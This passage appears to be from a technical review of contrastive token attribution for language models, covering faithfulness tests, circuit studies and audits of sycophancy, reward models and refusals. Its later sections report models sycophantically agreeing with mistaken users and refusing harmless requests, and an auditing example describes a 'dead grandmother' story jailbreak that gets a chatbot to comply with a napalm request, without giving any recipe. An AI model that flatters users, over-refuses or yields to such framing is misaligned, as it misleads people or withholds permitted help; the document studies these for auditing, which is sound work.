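Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, say that the work by Yin and Neubig and by Ferrando and colleagues mainly concerns plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to lists of expected words applies here. In "Most associations buy those libraries", both "Most" and "associations" show that the verb should be plural. If a model relied on "Most", a faithful heatmap would highlight that word, and Yin and Neubig's rule would count this as a mistake. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason.

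In "Even these trucks have often slowed", the rule identifies "Even" as the reason to prefer "often" to "ever". On such sentences, ordinary erasure had an MRR of 0.96 for GPT-Neo, but contrastive erasure had only 0.56. The low score is hard to interpret because the test cannot show whether contrastive erasure missed what led GPT-Neo to favor "often" or GPT-Neo relied on something other than "Even".

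Grammar tests are still better evidence than most lists of expected words, because sometimes only one word in the sentence could determine the right answer. In "Katherine can't help herself", only "Katherine" indicates gender. If a model reliably writes "herself" after women's names and "himself" after men's, it must be using the names. Arras and colleagues strengthen this inference by testing only sentences where the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. A heatmap that gives the deciding word no credit is therefore probably wrong. But the test doesn't show how much credit that word should get, or whether the model also used other words.

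Another problem with the comparison is that ordinary and contrastive scores explain different things. An ordinary score for "herself" also reflects why the model wrote a pronoun, and "help" may be part of the correct explanation for that. The rule concerns only gender, which the foil "himself" isolates. A better match with the rule therefore shows that the contrastive question is closer to the rule's question, but not that the method answers its question more accurately.

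Ferrando and colleagues report two results that come closer to testing faithfulness. When GPT-2 XL gave the ungrammatical word the higher logit, the evidence words tended to contribute less to the logit difference, as they should if the model depends on them. On the task about John and Mary, the scores showed name mover heads in GPT-2 small raising the logit difference and negative name movers lowering it, as earlier patching interventions had. However, this agreement concerns attention heads rather than words, and Ferrando and colleagues do not report whether ordinary scores would have agreed as well.

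### Do contrastive and ordinary scores differ?

Contrast can make token scores more faithful only if it changes them. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found that contrast hardly changes the scores in some tasks. They trained three older kinds of model, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, to classify texts, and scored the words with and without a foil.

Eberle and colleagues compared the top-scoring words from contrastive and non-contrastive heatmaps for film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the only classes. The two selections had an agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the full scores had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, the other class already serves as the foil in a non-contrastive heatmap.

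The way classifiers learn supports this. Each training example pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so they tend to become negatives of each other. If this always holds exactly, the logit difference is twice the first logit, and naming the foil only doubles every word's score.

They then used short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. For 100 biographies, they asked some annotators to mark the words that explained why the person was, for example, a surgeon, and others to mark the words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. With a foil, annotators marked about four words instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil, presumably because a physician would have one too.

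The models' scores did not show a similar effect. Eberle and colleagues took as many top-scoring words from each heatmap as people had marked and measured how well the two sets of words agreed. In most cases across the five occupations, agreement with people differed by at most 0.06 between contrastive and ordinary scores. They conclude that the two kinds of model explanation do not differ, and they report similar findings for eight classes of animal.

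However, two heatmaps can agree equally well with people and still differ from each other. If people mark four words and each heatmap picks out a different two of them, the heatmaps could have identical agreement with people but no word in common. The figure of 0.06 therefore doesn't show that the foil left the scores unchanged.

The biographies also contained little evidence that naming a foil would remove from the explanation. "Dental" appeared in every dentist's biography the researchers examined, and it favours "dentist" over all four alternatives. Asking why the model chose "dentist" rather than "nurse" should therefore give much the same answer as asking why it chose "dentist".

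A language model predicts from a wider range of alternatives than a classifier does, so its ordinary token scores can mix evidence about grammar with evidence about meaning, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also argues. Classifier scores don't need this separation because the labels don't differ in grammar.

The results from language models support this reply. MRR rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on "herself" and "himself", which could not have happened if contrast left the rankings unchanged. In the speech translation study by Conti and colleagues, a foil changed the heatmaps a lot under one formula and very little under another. So contrast can change the scores considerably, but how much depends on the formula and the task.

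The number of serious competitors also matters more than the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a chatbot has narrowed its first token down to "Sure" and "Sorry", which together have almost all the probability. The gradient of a log-probability, derived earlier, then reduces to

$$\nabla \log p_t \approx (1 - p_t)\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_f)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target, "Sure", and $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry". If "Sure" has a probability of 90%, the ordinary scores are a tenth the size of the contrastive ones, but they rank the words in the same order. An auditor who explains the log-probability of "Sure" would get almost the same heatmap without naming a foil. An auditor who explains its logit might not, because the logit can include influences that raise every token equally.

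### Changing the words with the highest scores

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the words that a method ranks highest and see what the model does. Deleting them has the same drawback as zeroing an embedding, since the result may be unlike ordinary text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore use a second language model, the editor, to write natural replacements:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the predicted label over the runner-up.
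2. The software masks the top 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps with text meant to suit the runner-up label.
3. If the prediction does not change to another label, the software masks 20%, then 30%, up to a limit of 50%.

A faithful ranking should flip the prediction with fewer changes, because it directs the editor to the words that matter. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma, a model from 2024 with two billion parameters. They had trained one version for each task, while the other was a general version that follows instructions. SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories on four topics. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts, using their smallest editor (lower is better):

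| Method | SST-2, trained | IMDB, trained | AG-News, trained | SST-2, general | IMDB, general | AG-News, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
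| Random ranking | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

KernelSHAP hides random combinations of words and fits an additive model to the results. The gradient norm here is the L1 version described earlier.

On film reviews, the gradient norm and erasure clearly beat a random ranking when the model had been trained for the task. With the general model, the best method beat random by only about four percentage points. On news stories, every method in the table did worse than random with the general model, and no method beat random consistently across the three editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%, which shrinks the differences, but there is little reason to trust a heatmap whose ranking does no better than random.

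These results give auditors reason for caution, because they usually study general-purpose chatbots rather than models trained to produce a few labels. Two of the methods also did well in Yin and Neubig's grammar test. Contrastive erasure had the highest average MRR there on GPT-Neo, but it did no better than a random ranking when the general version of Gemma was tested on news stories. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ, but they show that a method that does well on grammar may not do well elsewhere.

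Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how often each kind of change produced unnatural text. They counted a text as unnatural if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. With the general model on SST-2, deleting the highest-ranked tokens produced unnatural text in 20% to 81% of cases, depending on which of three methods had ranked them. Replacing tokens with a mask or an "unknown" marker produced it in 93% to almost 100% of cases, and the editors produced it in 1% to 11%.

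For the version trained on SST-2, all the figures were below 3%, even for deletion, although the text left after deletion was no more natural. Training for a narrow task seems to make a model less sensitive to odd wording. The choice of replacement also affected which method ranked first. With the general model, the three editors produced largely the same ranking of methods, while deletion and masking often produced different rankings.

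The poor results for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP may partly reflect how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made them contrastive. They divided the target's and foil's scores by their respective lengths before subtracting:

$$S^C = \frac{S^t}{\lVert S^t \rVert} - \frac{S^f}{\lVert S^f \rVert}$$

$S^t$ and $S^f$ are the lists of word scores for the target and the foil, and the double bars denote each list's length as a vector. As with rescaling heatmaps, shared evidence no longer cancels. In the earlier example, "from" contributed 4.0 to both "barking" and "crying", so its contrastive score should be 0, but this formula gives it −0.11, as if it favoured "crying". Integrated Gradients also used only five steps, which may have made its estimates less accurate. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of these two methods than of the other three.

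### The masking test on real failures

Tan and colleagues tested faithfulness on 60 randomly chosen failures from their four benchmarks. They masked the highest-ranked tokens until the model's first choice was no longer the wrong token:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

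These results are more relevant to auditing than the tests on film reviews, because the model chose from its whole vocabulary and the prompts came from realistic tasks. Masking fewer than two tokens on average was enough to remove the error, even though some prompts contained thousands. The highest-ranked tokens therefore seem to have affected the output, and LRP identified them more efficiently than gradients did.

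However, the test counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the model doesn't switch to the foil. Where the model wrote a forbidden comma instead of "and", replacing the comma with a full stop or with nonsense would count. A word could pass the test because the sentence makes no sense without it, even if the word didn't favour the comma over "and". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's figures show that masking is especially likely to cause this kind of damage. Tan and colleagues did not report how many tokens a random ranking would need, which would have helped show how easily the errors disappeared.

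They also found that LRP scores were more concentrated than gradient scores. The ten highest-scoring ordinary tokens had 52% of the total attribution with AttnLRP, 51% with the other version of LRP and 44% with gradients. Concentrated scores make a heatmap easier to read, but they can fall on the wrong words. In the comma example, gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that gradients are less faithful, but their argument again compares the scores with what people think should matter.

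Tan and colleagues, like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, used contrastive scores for every method. Their experiments can show that one contrastive method is more faithful than another, but not whether contrast itself helped, because neither study ran the same method without a foil.

### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

Evidence about patching has a similar gap. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it and checking that performance falls. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent, with parts that recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, so that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than on others. Their circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific, while circuits of individual neurons were specific but inconsistent.

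How consistent heads and MLPs are across a task's prompts depends on how often a component must recur to count as consistent. With RelP, components that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts made up 78% of a typical prompt's circuit, somewhat less than with EAP-IG. But even with EAP-IG, components that appeared in every prompt's circuit made up only 38.5% of a circuit on average. Few neurons appeared in the circuits of even three-quarters of the prompts.

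Li and Subramani also tested whether removing each circuit did more damage than removing an equal number of random components of the same types. It did for most circuits, but the difference was small for Boolean logic. Removing the neuron circuit for the task about John and Mary left the model's accuracy unchanged. A component can therefore recur across prompts without being essential to the task.

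For most tasks, removing only the parts unique to that task's circuit damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Building circuits from smaller units improved specificity more. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into parts that are often easier to interpret. These circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons, but only slightly more consistent.

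EAP-IG and RelP also ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores on the same prompt. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Since both methods estimate the effects of patching, at least one of them must be ranking many components inaccurately.

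All these circuits came from pairs of closely matched prompts, so an input contrast did not guarantee a specific circuit. But Li and Subramani named no foil, so their experiment does not show whether an output contrast would have made the circuits more specific.

Their distinction between necessity and specificity is useful for token scores too. Masking a word may remove an error because the word favoured the wrong answer over the right one, or because the model cannot interpret the prompt without it. The masking test counts both cases as successes, but a test of contrastive scores should separate them.

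### How to isolate the effect of a foil

Other faithfulness tests leave out the foil or use a different kind of contrast. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but ranks them only by their contribution to the correct answer. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that contrast makes scores for text classifiers more faithful, but it contrasts activations rather than a target and a foil. Comparing their results with those of Tan and colleagues wouldn't show the effect of a foil, because the models, tasks and attribution methods also differ.

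A fair comparison would change only the foil. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. They choose prompts with several plausible next words and name at least two foils for each target. The foils should depend on different words, as "crying" and "walking" do for "barking".
2. They run one attribution method on the target alone, once for its logit and once for its log-probability, and then on the target against each foil.
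3. An editor that doesn't know the foil replaces the same number of high-ranking words from each list with natural alternatives. A random ranking serves as a control.
4. They record how the target's logit and log-probability and each logit difference change.

The editor should not have access to the foil, because it could then insert words that favour the foil. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor did have access to the new label, so it could have changed a prediction by adding strongly positive or negative words in places that hadn't mattered before.

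*DeltaTrace* (2026) is a possible starting point. It runs the model on a prompt with and without selected tokens masked, and measures the change in a score based on the probability of a fixed stretch of text. It then divides that change among the masked tokens, so that their scores add up to the measured effect. Replacing the probability-based score with a logit difference would make the method contrastive. Individual token scores could still be wrong even if their total were right, so researchers would also have to change the tokens separately.

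We should expect contrastive scores to predict changes in the logit difference better than ordinary scores do, because that is the quantity they explain. Ordinary scores should likewise better predict changes in the target's logit. For erasure, both are true by definition when the change sets one word's embedding to zero. Showing that contrast makes a method more faithful would require contrastive scores to predict changes in the logit difference more accurately than ordinary scores predict changes in the target's logit.

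Contrast might make token scores more faithful because, when a method computes the contrastive score as the target's score minus the foil's, any error common to both cancels. Suppose replacing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2.0 and that of "crying" by 0.2. If a method estimates drops of 3.0 and 1.2, both are too high by 1.0, but their difference, 1.8, is correct. Errors in opposite directions add up. Estimates of 2.5 and −0.3 are each off by 0.5, but their difference, 2.8, is off by 1.0.

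More generally, if the two errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the contrastive error is

$$2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is above 0.5. Even then, the effect the score is meant to measure may shrink along with the error, so researchers would have to compare the error with the size of the effect.

Using two foils would also test whether the scores are specific to each foil. In the first "barking" example, only "dog" counted towards "barking" over "crying", and only "stop" counted towards "barking" over "walking". If such scores are faithful, replacing "dog" with a word that doesn't favour any of the three verbs should reduce the model's preference for "barking" over "crying" and leave its preference over "walking" almost unchanged. Replacing "stop" with a similarly neutral word should reduce the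 preference over "walking" and leave the preference over "crying" almost unchanged. Ordinary scores for "barking" cannot be used to predict this difference because they don't depend on the foil.

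## Whether contrast helps people predict and audit a model

Auditors need token scores that help them predict what a model will do or find out why it went wrong. Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive heatmaps help people predict a model's output. Later studies have used contrasts between tokens to investigate benchmark failures, gender bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong).

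### Guessing GPT-2's choice

Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and showed them unfinished sentences with two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself". The students guessed which word GPT-2 preferred, then said whether the heatmap had helped. The study used 20 word pairs, ten from BLiMP and ten that GPT-2 often confuses. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which produced 4,000 judgements.

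Each block of 40 sentences came with one of four kinds of heatmap or with none. GPT-2 had chosen the word in the original text only half the time, so students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word. The table shows how often they guessed GPT-2's choice:

| Heatmap | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
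| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

With 800 judgements per condition, contrast added 13 correct answers for gradient × input (1.6 percentage points) and 12 for erasure (1.5 points). Chance alone would often produce gaps of this size, since the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 points even if all the judgements were independent. Pooling the two methods gives a gain of 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to 4.9.

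Yin and Neubig nevertheless call the improvement significant. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in student skill and word-pair difficulty, and estimated the effect on accuracy at 1.5 points. The p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold. These adjustments can make an estimate more precise, but they would have to cut the standard error by more than half to produce that p-value.

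Other figures in the same appendix don't match the main results. The appendix reports a gain of 2.6 points on sentences where GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1.0 point where it was wrong. In the table above, contrast lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points where GPT-2 was right and raised it by 3.8 points where it was wrong. The appendix lists a single effect for five conditions, so it may not be comparing contrastive heatmaps with ordinary ones. The study's results are consistent with a modest benefit from contrast but don't establish one.

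With contrast, the share of judgements in which students called the erasure heatmaps useful rose by 18 points, but their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The usefulness ratings were still somewhat related to accuracy. With contrastive erasure, students guessed correctly 71% of the time when they found the heatmap useful and 54% when they didn't. But an auditor who chose a method by how helpful it felt would greatly overestimate how much contrast improves accuracy.

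The students' task also differs from an auditor's. Auditors are often most interested in a model's mistakes, and when GPT-2 was wrong, no heatmap raised the students' accuracy above 52.25%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor usually knows what the model wrote and wants to know what it would write if the prompt changed. A test closer to auditing would show people a heatmap, change a word of the prompt and ask them to predict the effect on the model's output.

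### What the heatmaps explained in real failures

Tan and colleagues used contrastive scores to explain model failures, a task closer to auditing. For each failure with a usable target and foil, annotators examined a heatmap of the prompt. If it didn't explain the mistake, they examined the graph of relevance between layers. The heatmap explained most failures in following instructions (IFEval), using apps (GAIA2) and programming (EvalPlus). In mathematics (MATH), a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph.

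An appendix analyses 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. The heatmap explained 34 of them, and the other 23 were left for the graph. About 145 failures on these benchmarks had passed the selection for a target and foil, so the proportion explained may differ in the full set. In the first round of labelling, annotators had an explanation to classify for 18 of 21 IFEval cases and 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases, but for only 5 of 16 MATH cases.

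One MATH graph traced an error mainly to the prompt's opening marker and to biases inside the model, with little contribution from the reasoning in the prompt. But every prompt opens with the same marker, so it can't explain why the model made this particular mistake.

The most common explanation, where one was found, was that the model had given too little weight to relevant words. This accounted for 70% of 20 IFEval failures, while 5% came from giving too much weight to irrelevant words and 25% from both. In the programming case where the model wrote "(a" instead of "(min", for example, it relied heavily on an earlier "(a" in the function's name and arguments. A larger Qwen3 model relied on it much less.

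The request for a Shakespearean itinerary without commas illustrates the main pattern. The target was a comma and the foil was "and", so a negative score meant that a word pushed the model towards "and". The key word in the instruction, "commas", did not get a negative score in Qwen3-0.6B but got a clearly negative one in Qwen3-4B.

Contrastive attribution can help an auditor see why the small model broke the rule. The instruction may have had no effect on the model's choice, or something else may have outweighed it. In the tonic case, "<<" pushed the model strongly toward the right choice, but "First" outweighed it, so an auditor might try removing "First" from the prompt. In the itinerary case, the instruction seems to have had little effect, so an auditor might try rewording it.

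However, when Tan and colleagues compare attribution methods on the itinerary prompt, they credit AttnLRP with giving "commas" high importance. Both descriptions could be true if the score was high and positive, meaning that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. But the instruction would then have backfired, which is different from having too little weight. Running the model again with "semicolons" in place of "commas" would help settle this.

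Two annotators often disagreed about what the heatmaps and graphs showed:

| Question | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | EvalPlus, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the heatmap or graph explain the failure? | 71.4% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 88.2% |
| Which pattern did the failure follow? | 38.9% | 40.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Each question had three possible answers. Two people who labelled the IFEval patterns at random, in the final proportions of 70%, 5% and 25%, would agree about 55% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed at first. Discussing the definitions helped, but Tan and colleagues report agreement after discussion only for EvalPlus. Even high agreement would show only that the annotators had learned to read the scores in the same way, not that their reading was correct. An auditor can reduce this problem by writing down which words should matter before looking at the heatmap,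 and by testing the reading with an edited prompt.

### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval prompts that the 0.6-billion-parameter model had failed, using the same targets and foils. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models preferred the foil in most cases. The researchers totaled the scores for each of three parts of the text: the instruction that set the rule, the task description and the answer so far. In the smallest model, the total for the instruction was not negative. In the larger models, all three totals moved in the negative direction, away from the error.

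They then followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through its training, using prompts it had failed after 1,000 steps of training on example answers. The model's preference for the wrong tokens fell steadily over later checkpoints. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly for the task description and the answer so far, while the total for the instruction fell more gradually. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies pushed all three totals further down, and a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers changed them less.

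The paper concludes that larger models make genuine improvements instead of exploiting misleading cues, but much of the evidence would look the same if they were exploiting those cues. Token scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which is negative when a larger model prefers the foil, so their total will generally be negative too. If the difference falls from 3 to −3, the scores must change by about six in total, whatever caused the improvement. AttnLRP does not preserve totals exactly, but negative totals in corrected cases still add little evidence beyond the fact that the model corrected them.

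The choice of prompts also favours the larger model or later checkpoint. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random fifth of all prompts. If we keep only the prompts that the first model failed, the second will get four-fifths of them right and look far better. This selection effect could explain some of the apparent improvement with size and training. A fairer comparison would also include prompts that the larger model or later checkpoint failed, or a random sample of all prompts.

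The change in the instruction's score is better evidence than a lower logit difference, which could have come entirely from the other parts. But all three parts changed in the larger models, and the sharpest changes in Olmo came from outside the instruction. Relevance also changed less steadily in one MATH example than in the overall trend. Its average at the final position was 0.69 in the smallest Qwen3 model, −1.29 in the next, 0.17 in the 4-billion-parameter model and −0.04 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

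Editing the instruction would be a more direct test. If removing the ban on commas makes Qwen3-4B write a comma but hardly changes Qwen3-0.6B's preference, the larger model is using the instruction and the smaller one isn't. If Qwen3-4B avoids the comma either way, it got the answer right for some other reason.

### Occupation and gender

Jacovi and colleagues used contrast to audit a classifier that assigns one of 27 occupations to a short biography. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. When the researchers hid names and pronouns, the model's preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points for biographies it had labelled "paralegal". Its preference for "paralegal" over "composer" fell by only 0.02 points. A single score for "paralegal" would have combined these comparisons, even though the bias was concentrated in one.

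Part of that gap comes from measuring the target's share of the two probabilities, which hardly changes when the foil is very unlikely. In an audit of hiring software, this measure is useful for showing where gender could change a decision, but it may miss a bias that hasn't yet affected any decision.

When the researchers instead removed gender information from the final vector, the change for "paralegal" over "attorney" was 80 percentage points, almost eight times as large. One possible reason is that hiding names and pronouns leaves other clues to gender in the biography. Another is that removing every direction that predicts gender also removes information about the job, because the two are closely related in these data. The 80 points could therefore overstate the bias.

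Hiding a name also removes clues to nationality and ethnicity. An auditor interested only in gender could change "she" to "he", replace the first name with a man's name from the same culture, and leave the rest of the biography unchanged. The change in the logit difference would measure the effect of that edit.

### Agreeing with a mistaken expert

Studies of sycophancy often use multiple-choice questions, where the target and foil are easy to name. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measures the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the honest answer, which equals their logit difference. It also presents every question with the two answers in both orders, because one of its models, Gemma 2 27B, chose option A 93% of the time. With only one order, a bias toward A could be mistaken for sycophancy.

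A study that scored tokens without a foil shows why the comparison matters. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five models questions together with a wrong answer from a fictitious expert. They used Integrated Gradients to score the words for the letter that each model chose, then calculated how much of the positive attribution fell on the expert:

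$$\text{authority share} = \frac{A}{A + Q}$$

Here $A$ is the sum of the positive scores in the text about the expert, including the expert's claim, and $Q$ is the same sum for the question and its options. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the share was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it resisted.

However, the scores measure effects on different letters in the two groups. Suppose the sentence "The correct answer is A" always adds 2 to the logit of A and nothing to the logit of B. The sentence gets a score of 2 when the model chooses A but zero when the model correctly chooses B, although its influence is the same. The expert's share would then be higher in the sycophantic answers even if the expert's words had an equal effect on every prompt. Scoring the claimed letter against the correct letter in both groups would avoid this, because the sentence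 would get 2 each time.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the highest-scoring words to build a vector that they added to the model's activations. In the most successful case, this lowered the rate of agreement with the expert from 96.1% to 25.1%. In four of the five models, the best result was between 24% and 26%. Less sycophancy is an improvement only if accuracy also rises. A model that guessed at random among four options would agree with the expert 25% of the time, so the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to answer.

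Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, combined both kinds of contrast. They kept questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. They patched activations from the plain prompt into the prompt with the user's opinion, and measured how far each patch restored the logit difference between the correct letter and the letter the user named.

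A patch could restore the original letter either by removing the user's opinion or by carrying the answer. To separate these effects, the researchers made a third prompt with no opinion and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's letter changed there too, but only because the model was following the content of the options. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patches from the plain prompt into this third prompt had almost no effect before layer 17, while patches into the prompt with the opinion began to work at around layer 12. The activations between these layers therefore seem to carry the user's opinion before the model chooses a letter.

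Disabling a few attention heads before layer 17 removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also tests whether inserting an activation from a prompt with an opinion into a run on the plain prompt makes the model sycophantic.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether their result depended on the letters. For each open-ended trivia question, they generated a plausible wrong answer whose first token differed from that of the correct answer, and used the two tokens as target and foil. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. This also held when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

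### Preferred and rejected replies

A bias in a reward model can spread to the chatbots trained with it. Because a reward model gives each reply a single score, an auditor can compare the scores of two replies much as a logit difference compares two tokens. *reward-lens* applies this comparison to two open models, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected replies for each.

The library divides the reward among the model's 64 attention and MLP layers. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness. But the components' contributions did not match the effects of patching them between the two replies. The rank correlation between contributions and patching effects averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example about helpfulness, the last MLP contributed the most, but the first MLP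 had by far the largest patching effect.

Each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, so it shows that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do. The patching results are also hard to interpret because the preferred and rejected replies are different texts, and replacing the first MLP's output at every position mixes them. This patch had an effect of 30.3, almost five times the average reward gap between helpful and less helpful replies, which suggests that it disrupted the model instead of transferring a preference. Two replies that differed only in one sentence, such as a compliment to the user, would make a cleaner comparison.

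*reward-lens* also compares replies that differ in possible biases. Both models appeared to penalise sycophancy, but this result comes from two pairs of replies. In one of the models, strengthening an internal direction associated with agreement raised the reward. These two findings needn't conflict, because agreement can be justified. An auditor would need many more pairs to find out what the model rewards.

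A layer can have a large share of the relevance without being a good place to intervene, because contribution and patching effect can differ. This is a reason for caution about Tan and colleagues' suggestion to correct failures by editing the final six to eight layers, where relevance changed most. Chen and colleagues found the useful heads in the first half of the model.

### An audit in five steps

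These studies suggest a procedure for auditing a specific behaviour. Suppose a chatbot with open weights refuses to explain how to make napalm, but complies when the request comes in a story about a dead grandmother. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **State the behaviour as a choice between tokens.** The auditor collects full replies to many prompts and labels them as refusals or compliance. If refusals usually begin with "Sorry" and compliant replies with "Sure", the difference between those logits is a reasonable measure.
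2. **Find a foil.** With "Sure" as the target, the auditor puts "Sorry" in its place and checks that the model goes on to refuse. If there are several common refusals, the auditor scores each one before combining them.
3. **Score the prompt's tokens.** The auditor computes contrastive scores and also keeps the separate scores for "Sure" and "Sorry".
4. **Edit the prompt.** The auditor replaces the highest-scoring words with natural alternatives, replaces the same number of random words as a control, and compares the changes in the logit difference and in the full replies.
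5. **Patch between the original and edited prompts.** If an edit changes the behaviour, the auditor patches activations between the two versions to find where the difference affects the output.

Suppose "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 2.0, and "grandmother" has a score of 1.5. If replacing "grandmother" with "colleague" lowers the lead to 0.4, the score was a good guide. If the lead falls only to 1.9, the score was misleading for this edit, and the auditor should try other words before patching anything. "Colleague" may have its own effect on the model, so several replacements are worth trying.

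The fourth step also helps with a practical problem in patching, which is the need for a matching second prompt. If changing only one or two words reverses the model's choice, the original and edited prompts form a suitable pair. An auditor who already suspects a word may not need the third step. For example, Chen and colleagues did not need token scores to find the user's opinion, because they had put it in the prompt themselves.

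A control for the choice of tokens is also useful. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compares its sets of refusal and compliance tokens with 16 pairs of random sets of the same size, eight of which also match the original tokens in the length of their unembedding vectors. If a layer pushes towards one random set over another as strongly as it pushes towards refusal over compliance, its effect on the refusal tokens is weak evidence of a role specific to refusal. The same control could be used for a heatmap, because a word that scores highly for many random pairs of tokens may have a large effect on the model's output in general.

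Some audits need only part of this procedure. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses three attribution methods to find words that trigger refusals of requests that should be harmless. A developer who only wants to know which phrasing causes the refusal can stop after confirming it with an edited prompt.

### Behaviours that one token does not capture

The procedure depends on a token choice that represents the behaviour, but the first token of a reply often doesn't represent it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines refusals in which "sorry" is the third token and "cannot", "can" or "don" is the seventh. For such a model, the auditor can score the first position where a refusal and a compliant reply differ. Even "sorry" may not indicate a refusal, since "I'm sorry to hear that" can introduce a helpful answer.

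Different kinds of refusal can also open with different words. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model tended to begin with "As" or "There" when it declined to answer a question for lack of knowledge. An audit based on "Sorry" could miss these replies. In the paper, a judge also assessed the complete replies.

Some refusals contain no telltale word. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has one category for replies in which readers have to infer that the model has not complied, and another for replies that carry out only part of the request. A chatbot could begin with "Sure" and then give only harmless general information about fire safety. An auditor relying on the logit difference between "Sure" and "Sorry" would classify this reply as compliance.

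Other behaviours develop over many tokens. A model that reasons before answering may start out neutral and end up agreeing with the user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) therefore measures the logit difference between the unbiased and sycophantic answers at intervals during the reasoning. A sudden change would show an auditor which step to examine. But token scores at that step would attribute much of the difference to the model's own earlier reasoning, which the auditor would then have to trace back to the prompt.

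Tan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by turning off the models' reasoning on three of their four benchmarks. When they turned it on for 21 IFEval failures, 16 kept the same labels. In four others, the model took a different path and the analysis needed a different target and foil. In the last, the model never stopped writing. They suggest extending the method to compare whole phrases or steps, which would suit mistakes that build up gradually.

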